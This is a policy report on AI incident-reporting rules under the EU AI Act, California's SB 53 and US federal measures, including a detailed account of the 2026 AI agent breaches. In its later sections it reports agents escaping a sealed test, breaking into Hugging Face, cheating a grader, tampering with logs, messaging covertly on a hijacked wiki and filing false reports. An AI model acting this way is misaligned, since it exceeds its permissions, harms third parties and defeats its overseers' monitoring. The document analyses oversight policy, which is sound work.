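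This right is useful if the firm asks precise questions. If it asks "Is the model safe for medical use?", the developer will probably send a link to the acceptable use policy. The developer would find it much harder to avoid "In your tests, how often did the model fail to recommend urgent care for chest pain, and was it worse in Portuguese?" But the firm can only ask about problems it suspects. The developer may already know of a failure the firm hasn't thought of, and the code doesn't clearly require the developer to disclose it without being asked.

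There is little safety reason to keep most of these facts from the firm. If it knew that a model underestimates chest pain, it could act immediately, while an attacker could do little with that knowledge. Disclosing the languages in the training data poses little danger either. Developers may not want to advertise their models' weaknesses, or may worry that patients' lawyers will quote a list of known failures. These are real drawbacks for developers, but probably small ones compared with a missed heart attack.

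Disclosing safeguards requires more care, because a detailed account of a filter would probably leak and help people get around it. The Lisbon firm only needs to know what kinds of question the filter blocks and roughly how often it blocks harmless ones. Anthropic's changes to Fable 5's safeguards in the summer of 2026 show why this information is useful. If a filter became stricter overnight, the service could stop answering questions about an infectious disease, and the firm might first learn of it from a patient.

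Changes to the model are harder to detect. The developer must update its documentation when it releases a new version and keep the old documents for ten years, but this part of the code doesn't require it to keep the old model running or to warn builders before the switch. Suppose the new version writes better code but reassures people with chest pain slightly more often. The documents could be up to date and still omit this change, which matters most to this firm. To catch it, the firm would have to run its own test cases against the model every week or so, and a small firm might not have the money or the doctors to do that well.

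Suppose the developer discovers that the model has contributed to a death at a different medical service. It has ten days to tell the AI Office. The Lisbon firm, which uses the same model for almost the same purpose, might never find out unless the developer or the AI Office chooses to tell it. A two-line warning would be enough if, like the aspirin warning, it named a specific risk and a specific action: "Version 4.2 may underestimate cardiac symptoms. Do not rely on it to rule out an emergency."

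A clinic that subscribes to the service has no right to the information under Article 53, which covers companies that integrate a model into an AI system but not those that only use the finished product. The clinic depends on what the Lisbon firm passes on. Because the firm must keep the developer's trade secrets confidential, it might be cautious and tell the clinic less than it is allowed to.

The firm could gain more rights by legally becoming a model developer, but it would also take on a developer's duties, and it would qualify only if it modified the model substantially. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that adapt a model become its legal provider only in exceptional cases, so a little extra training on medical conversations would not normally change the firm's legal status.

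If the firm's service counts as a high-risk AI system, other parts of the act will require the firm itself to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes how the draft would also cover indirect harm. If the service gave a doctor a wrong analysis and the doctor's decision then injured the patient, the firm would have to report it. The firm could then have to explain to the authorities a failure that the model's developer had known about and never mentioned.

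The 2026 amendment delayed some of the high-risk rules. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems, for instance, must now assess the effects on fundamental rights from December 2, 2027. (Medical devices also have reporting rules of their own.)

It is hard to tell how much information builders get in practice, because developers don't have to publish the completed forms. There is also little survey or interview evidence on whether builders read the forms or find them useful. The recommended answers are short, at 20 words on the model's architecture, 200 on its intended uses and up to 300 on suitable products. A survey could ask builders what they received, how long the developer took to answer extra questions and, probably most revealing, whether any answer changed their product.

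The Commission could close some of the gaps without a new law. Article 53 lets it amend Annexes XI and XII to keep up with technological developments, so it could expand the minimum list for builders to include known failures, the effects of safeguards and notice of major changes. Incident warnings might fit less easily, because Annex XII covers documentation about a model, not alerts. The AI Office could pass on short warnings itself, provided they contained no trade secrets or attack techniques.

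### The dispute over "serious incidents"

A developer has to report an incident only if it is serious, and lawyers disagree about what that means. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
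- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. In practice, the developer is the first to judge how serious an incident is, usually before anyone outside the company knows about it.

The test case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. Nobody died, no power station stopped, and the damage to property wasn't obviously serious. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Commission's guidelines and the code both treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code sets a five-day reporting deadline. But the guidelines aren't binding, a company can choose not to sign the code, and a court could decide that both go further than the act allows.

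Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. There are reasonable arguments for their reading of this case. A company may have to rebuild compromised servers, which looks like harm to property, and an attack that exposes personal data could breach privacy obligations. But both arguments depend on what the attackers happened to reach. An agent that breaks into a server and finds nothing of value may have behaved just as dangerously without causing any harm that the act lists.

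The reporting rules may not cover models that are still in testing. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside them because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported in September that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. OpenAI could argue that it never intended a real-world test, and Hugging Face could reply that the model affected real servers regardless of OpenAI's intent.

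Hugging Face would have the stronger argument. Lawmakers exempted research so that laboratories could experiment without regulators watching each test, and that reason no longer applies once an experiment damages someone else's computers. But the article's wording doesn't settle the question, and a company facing a fine would have good reason to insist on the narrower reading.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that the agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. Article 55's duties begin when a model goes on the market, so a breach by an unreleased model alone would be easier to leave unreported. This gap matters because a company's newest and least understood models are usually the ones it hasn't released.

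Some alarming behaviour causes no measurable damage. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI reported this to the Commission, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no deadline in the code clearly applies when a model does something unintended that causes no measurable harm. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. Outside researchers had found the agents before OpenAI or the AI Office did, and a deadline that depends on the developer's awareness doesn't start until the developer notices the incident.

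OpenAI reported both cases, so the Commission learned of them despite the unclear definition. A company that wanted to stay silent, though, would have had several arguments for not reporting. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents.

GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. But companies test their models constantly, and if every odd result in a sealed test counted as a near miss, the AI Office would receive far more reports than it could read. A workable rule could depend on whether the model got past a limit that its developer had relied on to contain it. The developer would include failed attempts to leave the test environment in a quarterly summary, but would have to report within five days if the model reached an outside system, even if the model was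 not on sale and did no damage.

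## What US rules make public and what they reserve for officials

Congress has passed no equivalent of Europe's AI Act, so most American rules on what AI developers must disclose come from the states. The first was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in 2026. It requires developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but incident reports and assessments of risk inside the company go to a state office in confidence. The federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements, although in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw two models.

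### What California makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

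| Information | Recipient | Deadline | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: how a large developer sets danger thresholds, tests models, protects their weights and handles incidents | Everyone | Yearly review; important changes within 30 days, with a justification | Staff and outsiders can compare promises with practice |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Everyone | By release | Users and deployers need them |
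| Summaries of a large developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | Everyone | By release | Readers can question the decision to release; a summary can leave out hazardous detail |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Outsiders can't test these models, and the details may be sensitive |
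| Critical safety incidents | OES | 15 days after discovery | Officials can respond without alerting attackers |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | Somebody has to act at once |
| Anonymised, combined information on incidents | Legislature and governor | Yearly from January 1, 2027 | Lawmakers can follow trends without exposing a company |

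The California Legislature exempted the confidential reports from public records requests because publishing them could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. This makes good sense for incident reports, since thieves who had just stolen a model's weights could learn from a public report how much the developer had noticed.

The case for confidentiality is less convincing for the assessments of internal use, which lawmakers originally meant to make public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. A public version could leave out the details that developers have some reason to worry about revealing, such as which company systems a model can reach or how far the company is ahead of its rivals.

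Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Similar labelling would make biological test reports easier to judge. But the act doesn't require developers to send the full text to anyone, so no US official routinely compares the two versions, whereas the EU's AI Office can.

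A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. But the act sets no minimum safety standard, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise little. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of 200 hours of red-teaming by outside experts.

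The act also protects developers' staff who work on these risks from punishment by their employer if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Late amendments removed this protection for contractors, who could include some of the specialists developers bring in to test their models.

A hospital that builds on a covered model can read about the model's intended uses and catastrophic risks. It won't learn how often the model gets a dose wrong, because the act doesn't cover everyday failures.

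### When an incident counts

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

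Only deception can be reportable before anyone has come to harm. Some invented cases show how much this leaves out.

| Event | Must the developer report it to OES? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights but haven't used them | No | Nobody has died or been injured |
| An agent escapes control and wipes a company's servers, causing $20 million of damage | No | Nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion |
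| The agent wipes a hospital's servers instead, and a patient dies as a result | Yes | Loss of control caused a death |
| A model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but police seize it in time | No | The risk didn't turn into harm |
| During ordinary work, a model secretly disables its monitoring | Perhaps | The developer has to judge how much the deception raises catastrophic risk |

Under the EU's voluntary code, the developer would have to report the stolen weights within five days. California's definition was also broader until late amendments limited some categories to events that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

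When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law. The law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, now says Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto a tougher bill in 2024 and sign this narrower one (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta write that both use essentially the same definition of an incident, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline would help after the death at the hospital but not after the theft of the weights, which the developer wouldn't have to report at all.

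Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law applies only to models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train. They would instead base coverage on how independently a system acts, what tools it has and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto research in which AI models that anyone can download powered a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and adapted its strategy as it spread. The developer of a downloaded model may never find out what it did, so Matias and Zhang want the companies that deploy such models to report incidents too.

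Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the narrow approach, arguing that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is a fair argument against making developers wait for a licence, but a weaker one for defining incidents narrowly, because near misses show a state which risks are real.

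SB 53's supporters say the law's purpose is to gather such evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom convened, called its own approach "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 applies this approach by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, which government bodies check. The paper adds that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

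### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends seven changes to the state and European rules. Two would have developers also report near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would then probably have to report four of the five hypothetical cases, and would find it much harder to leave out the secretly disabled monitoring.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The extension would cover only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", it would include some near misses. It might still exclude the agents that took over a disused German wiki, since a public wiki may hold nothing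 confidential.

Three of GovAI's proposals would make it easier to find out what happened in an incident. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents and near misses, developers would have to preserve specified data, and more reliable methods would identify whose agent was responsible. If a hospital found an unknown agent on its network, it would need to know which company to call, and that company would need to have kept the agent's logs. SB 53 requires developers to keep the passages they redact, but not the records of an incident.

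GovAI also suggests trying out safe harbours so that companies report early and candidly. SB 53 protects incident reports from public records requests but doesn't stop a plaintiff or the attorney general from using them as evidence. CIRCIA will prevent that for cyberattack reports, and California could copy that protection. Broader immunity would let a careless company escape punishment by reporting the incident.

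Kolt and colleagues describe another incentive, meant for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. This deposit might work for companies that care about the money, but one large enough to matter to the biggest developers would probably keep smaller ones out.

Under GovAI's last proposal, developers that report an incident would have to plan how to fix the failure, someone would check that they had fixed it, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. OES must review each developer's report, but SB 53 doesn't require it to reply, check the repair or warn anyone. OES may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list doesn't include deployers, rival developers or people harmed by the incident. Follow-up would be worth adding even if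 the definition of an incident stayed the same.

California may adopt some of these ideas. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reports (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations include broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The legislature would still have to pass them into law.

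### Federal access before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

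Outsiders can't easily check that description. The Information reported in early November that officials wouldn't release information about how the framework operates (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Early access can prevent harm in a way that a public report can't. If government testers find a dangerous flaw three weeks before release, the developer can fix it before any attacker has the model. But access alone doesn't lead to good decisions. Anthropic says US government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but nobody outside the government could see whether it had a procedure for weighing Amazon's finding against its own test results.

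This secrecy may also discourage people from sharing information with the government. Amazon's chief executive mentioned a worry, and a day later every customer had lost access to the product. The next executive with a similar worry may consult a lawyer before raising it. A developer deciding how much to show officials during the 30 days has the same problem, because it can't predict which result would lead them to ask for a delay.

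Officials have good reasons to keep some things secret, including unfixed flaws, test questions and intelligence about foreign attackers. But an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing who decides, what kinds of result lead to a delay, how a company can appeal, or how many models the government has examined. Europe's drug regulator similarly keeps patients' details confidential but publishes the minutes of its risk committee. Where the reasons for a decision are themselves sensitive, the government could brief Congress in private and publish the reasons once any flaw they reveal is fixed.

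Federal secrecy could also reduce what California learns. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. OES can choose to let developers satisfy the incident rules by following an equivalent federal rule, even one that doesn't require reports to California. It would be sensible for OES to allow this only if it gets a copy of each report.

### The White House accord

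On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The companies committed to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the first deadlines are December 31, when the companies are to have formed internal safety teams and hired outside auditors, and January 31, 2027, when minimum standards for internal controls are due.

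The auditors will therefore start work before the standards exist. At first they may have to check each company against its own safety framework, which would reward the companies that promised least. They will also depend on those companies for their fees. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under long-established standards and can face penalties for a bad audit.

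An outside auditor could still read the full text behind a redaction, which the public can't. Whether that helps anyone else depends on who receives the findings, and neither of the first two deadlines is for publishing them. A good arrangement would send the full audit to government evaluators and a short version to the public. The short version would name the auditor, give its conclusions and list anything the company had refused to show.

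The accord is voluntary, but a company that falsely claimed to comply might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which Merken and Scarcella note can pursue companies for misrepresenting the safety of their AI systems. They also describe a bill in Congress that would require developers to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm.

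Two California laws that Newsom signed in 2026 create standards for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, but Kuang points out that companies don't have to use them. If the standards are ready in time, the companies could choose auditors who meet them, which would give the federal commitment a standard it now lacks.

### Whether the officials can act

OES handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it is used to urgent warnings and confidential plans. It is a less obvious recipient for a quarterly summary of whether an unreleased model might evade its developer's controls. Judging that takes people who have tested such models, and AI companies want to hire them too. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, co-writer Michael Chen has since joined OES, another co-writer has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues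 say California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

Even with enough experts, OES has little power under SB 53. It can review a report and forward it, but it can't order the developer to fix or withdraw a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, though a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. Smaller developers must report incidents too, but the act sets no fine for those that don't. A company that follows its own framework and reports a serious incident on time hasn't broken this law.

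The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Its review covers the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to. It doesn't cover the definition of an incident, which most needs review, so lawmakers would have to take that up separately.

New York gives a new office, DIGIT, the job of both monitoring incidents and enforcing the RAISE Act. This should make it easier for the people who understand a report to act on it. The law is not yet in force, so DIGIT has no record to judge, and it may receive very few reports under the current definition.

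The Commerce Department is in the strongest position because it has testers at CAISI and can take a product off the market within hours. The June order showed that the department will use that power, and that it may do so before comparing the product with others that have the same flaw. A published procedure requiring CAISI's written opinion before any non-emergency shutdown might have helped, though more information from developers wouldn't necessarily have done so.

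### Secrecy or publication

Developers argue that they can tell officials more if their reports stay private. An early report is often wrong about the cause of an incident, and a company that expects its report to become public will write as little as possible. The report may also describe a weakness that still exists, or reveal to rivals how the company trains its models. These are good reasons to keep the first report private, even when the company has nothing embarrassing to hide.

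Critics reply that the public has so far gained very little from secrecy. GovAI observes that people learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents breached, and the developers' own announcements. Compulsory reports to the states played no part. The narrow definition has kept confidential reporting from being properly tested, so this doesn't prove that it fails. But Californians currently learn of incidents only if a developer chooses to disclose them or someone else catches its agents.

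Both sides could accept delayed publication of incidents. The developer would report everything to OES at once, and OES would publish a short account after the repair or a fixed period, naming the company but omitting the attack technique and trade secrets. Naming the company matters because so few companies train models of this size that anonymity would protect them little, and it would prevent customers from asking their supplier about the incident. A large developer could also publish the date and overall conclusion of each internal-use assessment while OES kept the details.

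The first annual report from OES could be nearly empty. If it is, readers won't know whether 2026 was a safe year or whether the agents' break-ins didn't count. OES could make the report more useful by adding how many incidents developers reported voluntarily, how many reports it received from the public, and how many of those it set aside because they didn't meet the definition.

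## Who was told about the AI agent breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers or sent them things nobody had asked for. Few laws clearly required the developers to report this, so they mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. One victim heard from the developer a day after it noticed the breach, and another waited a month. Attackers gain very little when a developer privately tells an organisation that an agent has been inside its systems, so the risk of a leak can't explain the difference in timing.

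### The four episodes and their dates

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it anyway. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI said the agents had obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, limited internal data and four private code repositories.

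A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Jones (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, it accessed no personal information and did not compromise the rest of Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

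Anthropic published a report on its own models' break-ins, and in October it disclosed some stranger cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. In the other, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July.

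A dash in the table marks a date that these accounts don't give.

| Episode | Event | Developer noticed | Affected party heard | Government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19; link to Hugging Face found July 20 | From OpenAI on July 20, after detecting the attack itself | EU's AI Office, date — | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
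| OpenAI and the Medicare site | June | About August 10 | September 10 | September 10; prime minister's office by September 15 | By September 24 |
| Gemini and three companies | Summer | — | — | — | Nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic and the visa forms | May and August | — | From Anthropic, date — | The State Department was the affected party | October |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | The police were the affected party | October |

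The August date for the Medicare breach is an estimate. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before giving notice, and Jones dates that notice to September 10.

Accounts of the Hugging Face breach differ on its dates. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes a six-day attack, while OpenAI dates the breach to July 11–13. OpenAI's timeline explains most of the difference. The agents regained internet access on July 8 and found usable Hugging Face credentials on July 10, but they didn't extract confidential data from Hugging Face's servers until July 11.

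Hugging Face stopped the attack on its servers and announced it before OpenAI's security team discovered, on July 19, what the agents were doing on OpenAI's own network. In its first public notice, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is easy to misread as meaning that OpenAI found the breach first.

### Slow to notice or slow to tell

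Services Australia heard about the breach ten to fourteen weeks after it happened. OpenAI took roughly six to ten of those weeks to notice it and another month to tell anyone in Australia. Philadelphia police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the false tip. Nearly all of that delay was in detecting it, according to the dates Hoefer gives.

A reporting deadline shortens only the time between noticing a breach and reporting it. If both companies had faced a 24-hour deadline, Services Australia would have heard roughly a month sooner, but the police would have heard at most about two weeks sooner. To tell the police any earlier than that, Anthropic would have had to monitor its models better. The delay of nearly two months in the Gemini case could have come from noticing late or reporting late, since it isn't clear when Google found out.

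Deadlines like those in the EU's code of practice start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company can also meet them by not looking very hard for incidents. A regulator could discourage this by asking when the incident happened and when it was detected, and for an explanation of any long gap between the two dates.

Slow detection may be the larger problem. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the AI companies think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes happened over the summer. If those escapes did happen, most of the affected parties have heard nothing, and no deadline for telling them has started.

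At OpenAI, some staff saw warning signs but didn't recognise how serious they were.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what this meant |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents in a hacking test, which were using an internal service to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
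| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of that service | Staff took it offline, closed some of the gaps and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Another alert showed unusual activity on the internal network | Staff began to stop the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On May 26, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. But if the team that noticed unauthorised internet access that week had traced it and told Hugging Face, the platform would have known more than six weeks before the breach that OpenAI's agents were using other people's credentials.

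OpenAI did quickly alert one outside company, JFrog, to a flaw in JFrog's software that the agents had exploited. It reported the flaw on July 6, a day after it found the damage. Security teams have long had a routine for telling vendors about software flaws, but they had no equally familiar routine for telling people about a misbehaving agent. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

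### What the affected parties could do

By the time OpenAI called, Hugging Face had contained the attack and replaced some of the stolen credentials. It had also worked out that the intruder was an AI agent, and OpenAI could tell it whose agent it was.

The two companies came close to finding this out earlier. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation, and the two companies matched their evidence within a day.

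Once both companies knew the source of the breach, OpenAI could stop the agents and share its records of their actions, and Hugging Face had less reason to expect a ransom demand. Hugging Face still had to treat its credentials as stolen, because the agents had put some of what they took where other people could find it.

Notifying Hugging Face alone couldn't reach everyone affected. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset on the platform into a public one, and the owner of that data would want to know. In an update on July 28, OpenAI said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and promised to notify the services directly. The account holders then depended on the services to tell them. OpenAI's report refers to one of these services only as "Organization 1", so that service's customers can't tell from the report that they should check their accounts.

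The Philadelphia police needed to know only that an AI model had made up the tip, so that officers could stop following it and nobody named in it would remain under suspicion. The State Department needed to know which 20 applications to ignore. Neither notice would have required research into why the model did it.

Such notices carry very little risk of misuse, since they mainly contain information about the recipient's own systems. The risk is higher when an agent finds a flaw in software that many organisations use. The developer should then give the technical details to the vendor, as OpenAI did with JFrog, and tell the other affected parties which accounts or machines to check.

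### Preliminary findings or a complete investigation

OpenAI apologised for how it handled the Australian breach. Fischer and Presta report that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. It eventually emailed a general public inbox.

Companies can have reasonable grounds for waiting to report an attack. First accounts are often wrong, as when UnitedHealth blamed a nation-state for an attack by criminals. A false alarm wastes the recipient's time and may lead it to shut down a service unnecessarily. Hoefer points out that companies also worry that a candid report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

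The Hugging Face breach shows how much harm an early and incomplete notice does in practice. OpenAI called its July 21 notice preliminary and later corrected or extended it in several ways:

- The notice said that one of the models was a "pre-release" model. On July 28, OpenAI explained that it was a research prototype never intended for release.
- The notice described the attack on Hugging Face but not the accounts on four other services, which OpenAI added a week later.
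- The notice said the agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents already had the answer by cheating. They carried on because they believed the grader would also check how they had got it, which it did not.
- The notice left out the warnings that staff had seen in May, June and early July.

Filling these gaps would not have changed Hugging Face's first steps. It could replace credentials and search its logs without knowing why the agents wanted the answers or whether OpenAI had ever planned to sell the model. The missing warnings mattered more to regulators and the public, who had to judge how well OpenAI supervised its tests. They could wait five weeks for a fuller account, but OpenAI should have said sooner that it was investigating earlier signs.

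Waiting can also destroy evidence. Suppose Services Australia keeps detailed records of visits to the site for 90 days (an invented figure), and the agent got in on June 10. The records of that visit would have disappeared on September 8, two days before OpenAI's email. A two-line message in mid-August asking the agency to preserve its records and check certain files would have saved them.

OpenAI's investigation would probably have gone better with help from Australia. OpenAI spent a month studying what its agent had done without asking the people who could see the other end of the connection. In the Hugging Face case, exchanging evidence confirmed a suspicion.

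Police sometimes ask the victim of a cyberattack to keep quiet so that the attackers don't realise anyone is watching them. That reason for secrecy hardly applies when the attacker is the developer's own agent, because the developer can turn it off.

OpenAI was right not to contact Hugging Face on July 19, when it had an alert about its own network and nothing linking that alert to anyone else. It called a day later, once it had found the stolen credentials. It seems roughly right that a developer should tell an affected party once it has good evidence that its agent touched that party's systems, and it can explain the cause later. The first message should go to a person who handles security and say what happened and when, what to check, what the developer doesn't know yet, and when it will write again.

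### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

On August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report, three outside researchers published their own account. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked for METR on contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment from OpenAI, according to beSpacific's repost (2026) of the report's introduction.

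In the review, the researchers counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. People had previously thought one or two agents were responsible, the Washington Examiner reports. About 95% of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased model, so a rule covering only models on sale would not have applied to most of them.

The researchers also described the agents' reasoning in more detail. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and that some tried to tamper with its logs. Rival developers can use this finding, because those that rely on logs to notice misbehaviour need to know that agents may try to alter them. Hugging Face had less use for it, since it could close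 the holes in its systems without knowing the agents' motives.

OpenAI could redact the report. METR stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report said so. Readers of a redacted document can seldom learn whether the cuts affect its conclusions, and this assurance came from people who had seen the missing passages. More outside reviewers should include a statement like this in their reports.

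The review had serious limits. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, note that the researchers had no access to the unreleased model and got the fuller data only late in their work. Greenblatt said that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" when that data arrived, during their last time at OpenAI. Another week might have changed it further. Even if all three researchers had worked all six days, each would have had to read nearly 4,000 messages and files a day to cover everything. They therefore relied heavily on AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the material.

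OpenAI also set the dates and subjects the researchers would examine. Redwood Research's copy (2026) gives the period as June 26 to July 13, and the researchers concentrated on the last week. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs.

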